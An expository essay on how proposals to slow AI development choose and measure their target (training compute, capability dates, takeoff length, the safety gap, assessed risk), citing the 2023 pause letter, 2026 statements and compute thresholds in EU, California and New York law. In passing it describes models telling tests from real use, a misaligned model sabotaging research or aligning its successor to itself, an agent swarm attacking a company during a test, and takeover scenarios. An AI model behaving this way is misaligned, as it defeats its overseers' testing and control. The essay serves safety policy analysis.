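# Defining and measuring the quantity that an AI safety policy controls

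## What a proposal to slow AI has to specify

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) ask companies or governments to hold back the development of AI systems until people can better understand or control them, or have had time to adapt. The demand reached a wide public with an open letter in March 2023, and in 2026 chief scientists and chief executives of the leading AI companies took up versions of it. AI development has several speeds, though much of the debate treats it as having only one. "Slow AI down" can mean that developers use fewer arithmetic operations to train a model, that a given capability arrives later, that AI systems do less of the research that leads to the next AI systems, or that customers get a finished model later.

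A proposal to slow AI has to specify a target variable, the quantity that the policy is meant to change. The candidates lie at different points in the life of a model, and a policy can change one without changing the others. If a government forbids a company to sell its new model for six months, the company's engineers can still use the model and keep working on its successor. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but leave today's safe applications on the market.

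### From chips to customers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. Developers train it on many thousands of chips in data centres. The chips' work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 180 days, the training compute is about 10^26 FLOP.

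A limit on pretraining alone would miss a growing part of AI progress. Pretraining shapes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by training the model to predict a vast body of text and other data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability come increasingly from such work after pretraining, and from letting a model use more computing power during inference, when the trained model produces output. Larger pretraining runs still help too.

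It would also miss gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. If efficiency doubles within a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of that year yields what 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have yielded at the start. A run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. With the start of the year as the reference date, this run's effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

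Developers then test the model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

A developer may use a model internally without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the use of an AI system within the company that developed it, and most of the definitions of "deploy" that the report examined allow for more than public or commercial release. The main internal use is AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models to work on automating this research, with limited outside oversight.

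In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, uses the term loosely, to mean that AI systems take over meaningful parts of the work of designing and training their successors. Fortune (2026), reporting on research by the AI company Anthropic, uses it strictly, for a process in which no human drives the individual steps, usually called full recursive self-improvement. A rule that bans recursive self-improvement has to specify which sense it means, because companies already do the loose form every day, while nobody had yet achieved the strict form as of June 2026, according to Anthropic.

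Releasing a model gives customers access to it, usually through the company's own servers, and its capabilities begin to spread. Competitors can distil the model by training their own models on its outputs. Thieves can copy the weights even if the model is never released. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this spread as a reason to slow development even in one country, because Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal if American companies had weaker models and algorithms.

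An invented timetable shows how much the candidates can differ. A developer starts training a 10^26 FLOP model in month 0 and finishes in month 6. Its researchers start using the model that day, and the developer releases it in month 8, after two months of testing. The developer's methods double in efficiency every twelve months. Each rule below applies without the others.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability reached | First use in AI research | Release |
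|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | month 6 | month 6 | month 8 |
| Release three months later | 10^26 | month 6 | month 6 | month 11 |
| No use in AI research for three months after training | 10^26 | month 6 | month 9 | month 8 |
| Training starts three months later | 10^26 | month 9 | month 9 | month 11 |
| Training compute limited to half | 0.5 × 10^26 | month 15 | month 15 | month 17 |

In the last row, training with half the operations on the same chips takes three months instead of six. Better methods make half the operations sufficient for the original capability from month 12, so the developer reaches it in month 15. The rule still allows the developer to train a weaker model in the meantime. If it starts in month 0, that model is ready in month 3 and on sale in month 5, three months before the original one would have been. The rule would then delay the capability by nine months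 but bring the next release forward. In the third row, the public gets the model a month before the company's researchers may use it to build another. The table follows only one model, but the restriction on research use would mainly affect its successor, which the developer would have to build with help from older models.

### The demand, from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 1,100 people signed within a week, and the count later passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) reported that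 the early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture.

No pause followed, but three years later AI companies brought the idea back to prominence. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. The company suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, but Scientific American found it "short on specifics" about the mechanism.

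On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They added that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. In one sentence, they ask the US government to support joint work between countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

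The statement carried weight because of who signed it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August, Willison put the total at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signatories were still a small minority of the staff at their companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a calculation from LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

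The statement called for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it, though newspapers could easily have reported it as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to do not want a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow development, but he wanted a plan for how to do it. Other signatories went further. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon want an indefinite ban.

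In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and asked for slower gains in capability now, without a halt to training. It proposed doing this through outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within democratic countries and then coordination worldwide. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors. It also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Smaller research continued, though, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that finished models had kept coming out on schedule that autumn.

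By then "pacing" was widely used, but for different quantities. AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating the date at which AIs above a stated capability level are created within a jurisdiction. The blog Noahpinion uses it to mean slowing the development of capabilities, and describes the main dispute as whether to curb the use of AI in designing better AI. UA.News reports that on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These would cap the level of intelligence without limiting how fast anyone could reach it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, opens with the question of what it means to pace the frontier.

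### Six blanks to fill

A proposal to slow AI has to specify six things, which are enough to make it something a company could obey and an inspector could check. It has to state whom it binds, which variable it is meant to change, and the unit for measuring that variable. It also has to give a baseline (the level, date or trend against which to judge the change), the size of the change, and how long the restriction lasts, either as a period or as a condition for lifting it. For the 2023 letter, they are as follows.

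| Entry | In the 2023 letter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | "all AI labs"; "all key actors" | a list, or a size above which a laboratory counts |
| Variable | the power of systems in training | a definition of power |
| Unit | none | the whole entry |
| Baseline | GPT-4 | a figure for GPT-4 |
| Size of the change | no training above the baseline, no limit below it | nothing |
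| Duration | at least six months | an end date or a condition for ending |

The failure to define a unit of power is the most serious problem, because the GPT-4 baseline depends on it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so call it G. One laboratory trains a model with 0.8 G and methods twice as efficient as OpenAI's. Its effective compute, measured against GPT-4's methods, is 1.6 G. A second laboratory uses 1.5 G with methods half as efficient as OpenAI's, so its effective compute is 0.75 G. If power means training compute, the first laboratory may proceed and the second must stop. If power means capability, and capability follows effective compute, the reverse is true. Each laboratory could claim in good faith to be observing the pause and accuse the other of breaking it.

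Other passages of the letter add to the ambiguity. It quotes with approval a remark by OpenAI that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth rate of the compute used for new models. Such a limit would let training runs get bigger every year, only more slowly, whereas a stop above a fixed level would forbid any run bigger than GPT-4's. The letter also calls for research to continue making existing systems "more accurate", among other improvements. A GPT-4 made more accurate by months of further reinforcement learning is plausibly more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter doesn't say whether the pause forbids it. The pause must be "public and verifiable", but verifying it requires a measurement with a defined unit.

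The duration is also incomplete, because six months is a minimum and the signatories do not say what would have to be true for training to resume. They could have tied the end of the pause to the safety protocols they wanted, or its start to a test result. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the early calls for a moratorium were not linked to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's site sets a condition instead of a period. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support, although someone would still have to decide when a consensus is broad. Amodei objects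 to the 2023 pause itself, arguing that the months would have been wasted because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to have learnt much about controlling dangerous AI from them.

The vagueness is defensible in an open letter, because its drafters lose some signatures with every detail they specify. thezvi makes this case for the July 2026 statement, which leaves nearly all six entries open. People who disagree about the size of the danger and when to act could all sign it, and he thinks it is about as explicit as it could be with that list of names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he quotes at length, points out a drawback. A phrase such as "address emerging risks" lets one reader think of models that break out of a test environment and another of human extinction, and those readers would want very different policies. Both men have a point,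 but the defence applies only to letters. The July signatories asked for tools and could leave the settings for later, whereas the 2023 signatories asked every laboratory to stop immediately, and a laboratory willing to comply would have had to invent the rule itself.

Such a rule was possible even then. With figures chosen only for illustration, it might have read: "From 1 June to 30 November 2023, no company that has ever spent more than 10^24 FLOP on a single model may start or continue a training run above 10^25 FLOP, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning together." This specifies the companies, the variable (training compute per model), the unit (FLOP), the baseline (10^25), the change (nothing above it) and the dates. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could enforce it. However, it would have allowed the first of the two imaginary laboratories to train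 a model better than GPT-4, provided that 0.8 G was less than 10^25, because training compute is a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters. Specifying all six items makes a proposal enforceable, but whether it reduces the danger depends on how closely the chosen variable tracks that danger.

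## Choosing the variable from the safety argument

Anyone who drafts a rule to slow AI has to decide why slower AI would be safer, because different reasons call for controlling different variables. A rule that gives legislators an extra year to pass laws may not help engineers who need more time with the most dangerous models.

The reasons are easier to compare in a common notation. Let c(t) be the capability of the frontier at time t. Treating capability as one number is a simplification, since a model can be strong at hacking and weak at biology, but it makes the candidates precise:

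- The rate of change of c, written dc/dt, is the capability that the frontier gains per month or year.
- T(c*) is the date on which the frontier first reaches c*, a level that someone considers dangerous.
- T(c2) − T(c1) is the time that the frontier takes to get from one level, c1, to a higher one, c2.
- The gap is c(t) − s(t), where s(t) is the highest level of capability that developers know how to keep safe at time t.
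- The risk, R, is the probability of a stated catastrophe within a stated period.

### Speed and dates

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued for limiting the rate in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He said that once AI can do all the research work of an AI company, software progress (improvement that does not come from using more compute) might become ten times faster. Over the previous decade, training algorithms had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so ten years of gains in one year would make them about 10,000 times as efficient. He feared that this acceleration might come just when models acquire extremely dangerous abilities and when alignment methods, the techniques for making models do what their developers intend, stop working. He did not think any company's procedures could handle tenfold progress. He proposed that each company state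 how fast it could safely go, and raise that limit as its procedures improved.

The acceleration may never come. Davidson considered the slowness of large experiments the best reason to doubt it, though not a decisive one. If the acceleration doesn't come, nobody will reach a limit set well above today's rate, so the limit won't hold anyone back.

A limit on the rate has a different weakness, because the frontier still reaches every level eventually. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. The car goes over the edge at any of these speeds, so he wants it to stop. Slower driving does help in ordinary fog, if the driver can see further than the car's braking distance. The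 dispute is therefore partly a factual one about whether tests would reveal a dangerous level before developers reached it. If they would, a lower rate gives people time to react. If not, the rate is the wrong variable, and a proposal should fix a level that nobody may pass.

AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios, defines pacing as moderating the date T(c*), so anyone who uses its definition has to specify both the level and the jurisdiction. In the group's *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

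A later date is worth having if people can use the extra time for work that doesn't need the dangerous models, such as passing laws, negotiating treaties and securing data centres. Larsen and Dean (2026) make a similar argument in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that capping the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities would delay the intelligence explosion (a burst of progress driven by automated AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime.

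Amodei also argues from the date when models reach critical levels. He writes that an extra year or two before then could greatly reduce the danger. One of his examples would serve as a definition of c*. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

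Some politicians want the date never to arrive. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The bill would make T(c*) infinite without slowing progress below c*.

### Time with powerful models, and time for safety work

AI Futures Project describes a takeoff that begins with Automated Coder (c1), AI that fully automates coding, and ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI (c2), which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It argues that going too fast is riskier late in takeoff, and that an extra month is also more useful then because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. It therefore criticises rules that hold research compute to a constant percentage, since most of the time they gain comes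 at relatively low levels of capability. The variable that fits this argument is the length of takeoff, T(c2) − T(c1), with the extra months as close to c2 as possible.

The safety argument depends on whether people can trust a model's help with AI research. A misaligned model that works on its successor could sabotage the research or align the successor to itself. AI Futures Project gives this as a reason to keep new models out of AI research for a time.

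Amodei's main argument is about the gap between capabilities and risk prevention. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough that prevention "has time to keep up". His proposed law would regulate this gap directly, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, rather than capping compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei gives no values for them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a version with checkpoints, in which a model that reaches a threshold needs evidence of specific safety properties before it can advance.

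Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar proposal for OpenAI in November 2026. Developers would agree on a measured limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A rule about the gap lets capability advance quickly if safety work does, and becomes a ban if safety work stalls, so it sets neither a date nor a speed. Developers can also narrow the gap by holding back c or by raising s. UA.News reports that Anthropic, along with its six-week delay, moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security teams. That transfer would narrow the gap even without the delay. However, s is hard to measure. Nobody has a scale for the most capable system that today's methods could keep safe, so an agency would have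 to settle for evidence about particular properties.

### Two policies that end on the same day

An invented example shows how a policy can change one variable without changing the other. On 1 January 2027, the frontier and safety work are both at 0 points on some scale. Automated Coder (c1) is at 12 points and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at 30. Without any policy, the frontier gains one point a month. Policy A delays c1 by a year but keeps the 18-month takeoff. Policy B keeps the date of c1 but lengthens takeoff to 30 months. Safety work gains 0.5 points a month until c1 and 0.8 afterwards, because researchers then have better models to study and work with.

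| | No policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reaches c1 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier reaches c2 | 1 July 2029 | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Rate before c1 (points a month) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rate during takeoff (points a month) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gap at c1 (points) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gap at c2 (points) | 9.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

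Both policies delay the most powerful AI by one year, so they are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the date of c2. Only policy A gives a legislature another year to write rules before AI automates coding. But policy A does not address Davidson's worry, because once takeoff begins, progress is as fast as it would have been without a policy. Policy B slows takeoff by two fifths and gives researchers twelve more months with models above c1, the kind of time that AI Futures Project values most.

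Which policy is better depends on when the gap matters. Under policy A, the gap is zero when takeoff starts and then grows to 3.6 points. Under policy B, it is already 6 points when takeoff starts and closes by the end. If a gap of 5 points is enough for a disaster, policy B is worse, because its gap exceeds 5 points before AI has automated coding, while policy A's never does. If the gap matters only at c2, policy B is better, but this advantage depends entirely on the assumption that safety work speeds up at c1. If safety work continued at a constant speed, both policies would end with the same gap, since each allows 42 months of it.

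The risk of theft is another argument for policy A. AI Futures Project concedes that more time at low capability levels might be good if companies cannot prevent theft and distillation. Under policy B, thieves have an extra year in which models above c1 exist but models at c2 do not.

### What a rule can act on

A rule can change T(c2) or the gap only by acting on something that companies do or own. In August 2026, AI Futures Project listed eight such targets. The table matches each target with the variable that regulating it would mainly change.

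| Target | Example of a rule | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability of frontier models | no model above a stated score | postpones T(c*) for levels above the score |
| Allocation of compute | a minimum share for serving customers | lowers the rate |
| Supply of compute | government control over chips | lowers the rate |
| Results of quantitative risk assessments | a maximum risk per month | limits R |
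| Use of AI to automate AI research | only models at least nine months old | lengthens takeoff |
| Human AI researchers | fewer people working on capabilities | lowers the rate, and narrows the gap if they move to safety |
| Public deployment of models | a delay before release | none on c(t), which includes unreleased models |
| Incentives to produce research | compulsory publication of all research | lowers the rate |

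These effects are tendencies, and they vary with the level of capability. AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that a limit on the age of models used in research would allow faster progress at low capability levels than the group's compute shares would, and slower progress at high levels, so its result would be closer to policy B. The group adds that such a limit has its largest effect in worlds where takeoff would otherwise be fast. Someone who doubts that rapid self-improvement will happen might therefore accept the limit because they expect it to change little.

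Besides the target, AI Futures Project classifies proposals by their mechanism, the authority behind the rule, who audits it, and how much access the auditor has. The mechanism can be, for example, a percentage limit, an absolute limit, a tax, a subsidy or a requirement. Auditors might be government officials, independent firms, staff from competing companies or AI systems. They might see only public documents, or they might work inside the company. Because of these differences, two proposals with the same target can vary greatly in strength. A voluntary limit on measured capability that companies check themselves is much weaker than a legal limit checked by auditors who work inside the company.

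### Limiting risk directly

AI Futures Project regards most of its proposals as imperfect proxies for lowering risk, and its favourite would limit assessed risk directly. It relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Governments would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each company. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the company's operations lead to a catastrophe during a specified future period. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a legal maximum. The estimates must look forward because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure after it happens.

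For illustration, the group supposes that takeoff at full speed would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The regime could lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group says that with three frontier companies, 40% works out to an average of roughly 1% per month.

Compounding the monthly risks confirms the figure. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99^54, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%. A total of exactly 40% requires 0.94% per company per month. The full-speed risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5%, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by more than half to reach 40%.

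However, the calculation holds only for an 18-month takeoff, and a rule that slows development would make takeoff longer. Over the 30 months of policy B, a risk of 1% per company per month compounds to 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly risk of 0.57% per company. More time between c1 and c2 lowers total risk only if the monthly risk falls enough to more than offset the added months. A monthly limit therefore needs to be set for an assumed duration or paired with a limit on total risk. The 1% is also an average. AI Futures Project would set the maximum for a single month higher, because early takeoff is probably less dangerous than late takeoff.

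AI Futures Project itself calls this threshold enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread over about 730 hours, is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the catastrophe would be the permanent disempowerment of humanity instead of a plane crash. The group based the number on what the United States could achieve alone, not on what people ought to tolerate, and would lower it if China regulated too. It still expects companies to find 1% hard to meet. They might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules that make staff follow those plans.

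A limit on assessed risk is attractive because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. Suppose a company catches its model trying to align the next model to itself. The company should preferably withdraw the model until it has a remedy, although slowing down would probably help too. Withdrawing the model lowers the company's assessed risk, so this limit gives it a reason to do so. Under a limit on compute, withdrawal would not change the company's position. Companies would also gain from using safer but less efficient designs, even ones that need ten times the compute. And if a company can show that a more capable model is safe, it may use that model for safety research.

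The scheme's weakest point is that the number would come from the assessors' judgement. AI Futures Project says the scheme depends on competent third parties making accurate quantitative estimates. The evaluation organisation METR already assesses several companies, but its risk report contains no such estimates. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A late criterion, such as a billion deaths, might be met long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early criterion, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but harder to agree on, and still somewhat vague.

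Companies would press the assessors to find their AIs safe, and AI Futures Project thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that resists this pressure. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify the related risk reports in Amodei's second essay in a way that a determined company would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. A poor version of the scheme could do harm by replacing rules that are harder to manipulate.

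Governments could also misuse risk assessments. They could pressure an assessor to raise the risk estimate for a company they dislike, and the company would struggle to prove bias because the estimate is a judgement. Officials cannot use a compute limit to single out a company, because the limit applies equally to every frontier company. A compute limit also makes bribery easier to expose, because whether a company stayed within its allocation is a matter of fact.

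The group also objects that an assessor who estimates the risk of the next few months may miss harms that occur later or through someone else, for example when a competitor steals the model. Companies would have good reason to keep near-term risk low but less reason to pay for alignment research that matters years later.

### Closeness to harm against ease of measurement

The more closely a variable tracks the harm, the harder it usually is to measure. Assessed risk tracks the harm most closely, but two honest assessors may differ by a factor of ten. An auditor can count chips and hours to within a few per cent, but a company that stays within its allocation may still build something dangerous with better algorithms. Measured capability falls between these two, both in how closely it tracks the harm and in how hard it is to measure.

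Pachocki's proposal shows the drawback of a middle position. He would base the common limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), where lower is better. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years and considers it a good guide to general intelligence. But Pachocki concedes that it does not correspond to any task people care about, and that letting a model reason step by step drastically raises its capability without lowering its perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a text equally well, with a total error of 900 units, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their errors per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A naive regulator would think the second model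 far more advanced.

A drafter can partly avoid the trade-off by enforcing the rule with an easy measure and setting the limit with one closer to the risk. AI Futures Project suggests this for its compute shares: auditors would check how companies use their chips, while the government would measure the capability of frontier models and change the required shares if progress was too fast. Compliance is then a matter of record. Officials still have to judge how strict the rule should be, but they make one judgement for the whole industry, so it is harder to use against a single company.

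## Limiting computing power

Training compute was the first measure of an AI model that governments wrote into law. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 in 2024. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted its 10^26 threshold.

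The main advantage of compute as a measure is that people can count it, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes at least 53,000 chip-weeks, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for a little over three months. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, but can test the model's capability only once the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the developer's code. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small companies.

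Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Scaling laws are statistical regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. A smaller error usually means a more capable model, which can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold therefore usually gets a weaker model, so the threshold is fairly hard to game. But Heim and Koessler regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They recommend using it only as a first filter to identify models for regulators to examine. Tests of each model should then determine what safeguards it needs.

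### The thresholds now in law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has that figure. A company may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, with their estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025).

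The two American laws add a test of the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but reserves its heavier duties for those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same two tests. The legislature originally used compute to define large developers as well, but switched to revenue in a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

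| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above 10^25 | above 10^26 | above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | none | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Duties of every developer above the compute threshold | notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
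| Extra duties above the revenue threshold | none | publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | as in California, and file a disclosure statement every two years |
| Highest penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

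A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has to report incidents in both states, but neither state requires it to publish a safety framework, even though the company's smaller size doesn't make the model less dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in the law, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

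None of these thresholds limits the speed of AI development. A large company may train a model with 10^27 operations this year and one with 10^28 next year if it files its reports and follows its own framework. The laws use compute to fill in only one of the six entries that a proposal to slow AI needs, which is whom the rule binds. New York comes closest to a stop, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessments. The European Commission has stronger powers, although crossing the threshold is still legal. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market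 since 2 August 2026.

A compute threshold can also determine which models must pass a test. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that outside organisations should test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He didn't specify the threshold, but its exact value would matter less than that of a cap, because a model above it could still be sold if it passed.

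### What a count of training operations misses

Fixed thresholds go out of date. Training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models soon covers ordinary ones too. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had made no commitment. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

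It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. The reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips bring more small companies above it and that experience may show models just above it are harmless.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve depend on what is being measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that efficiency grows about threefold a year, and another estimate puts it at about sixfold. Both figures are used for frontier progress, meaning how much more the leading developers get from each operation than they did a year earlier. Estimates of 16 to 60 times a year are for catch-up, meaning how fast the minimum compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up is faster partly because followers, unlike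 the leader, can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

The catch-up figures show how quickly the compute needed for a capability can fall below a threshold. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP when it was new, a follower could match it with 10^25 FLOP after ten months at a catch-up rate of 16 times a year, or after less than seven months at 60 times a year. At the frontier rate of three times a year, this would take more than two years. The catch-up figures are therefore the better basis for a threshold meant to keep a particular capability out of unregulated hands, while the frontier figures are the right ones for estimating how much a cap would slow the leaders.

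Policies that set thresholds for training compute must specify whether to count reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, since later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. That argument is weaker now because developers get more of their gains from reinforcement learning. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards their thresholds. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain its provisions, also include the compute used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission (2025) guidelines contain an annex on training compute, although the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

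Even a complete count may understate the effect of this later work. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and another 5% on improvements. The total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If the improvements match those estimates, the model performs like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

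A cap on training compute does not count inference. A developer can let a finished model reason for hours instead of seconds, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. Either can make the model much more capable without adding any training compute. The cap would also encourage developers to do this, because chips they cannot use for a larger training run are available for longer reasoning.

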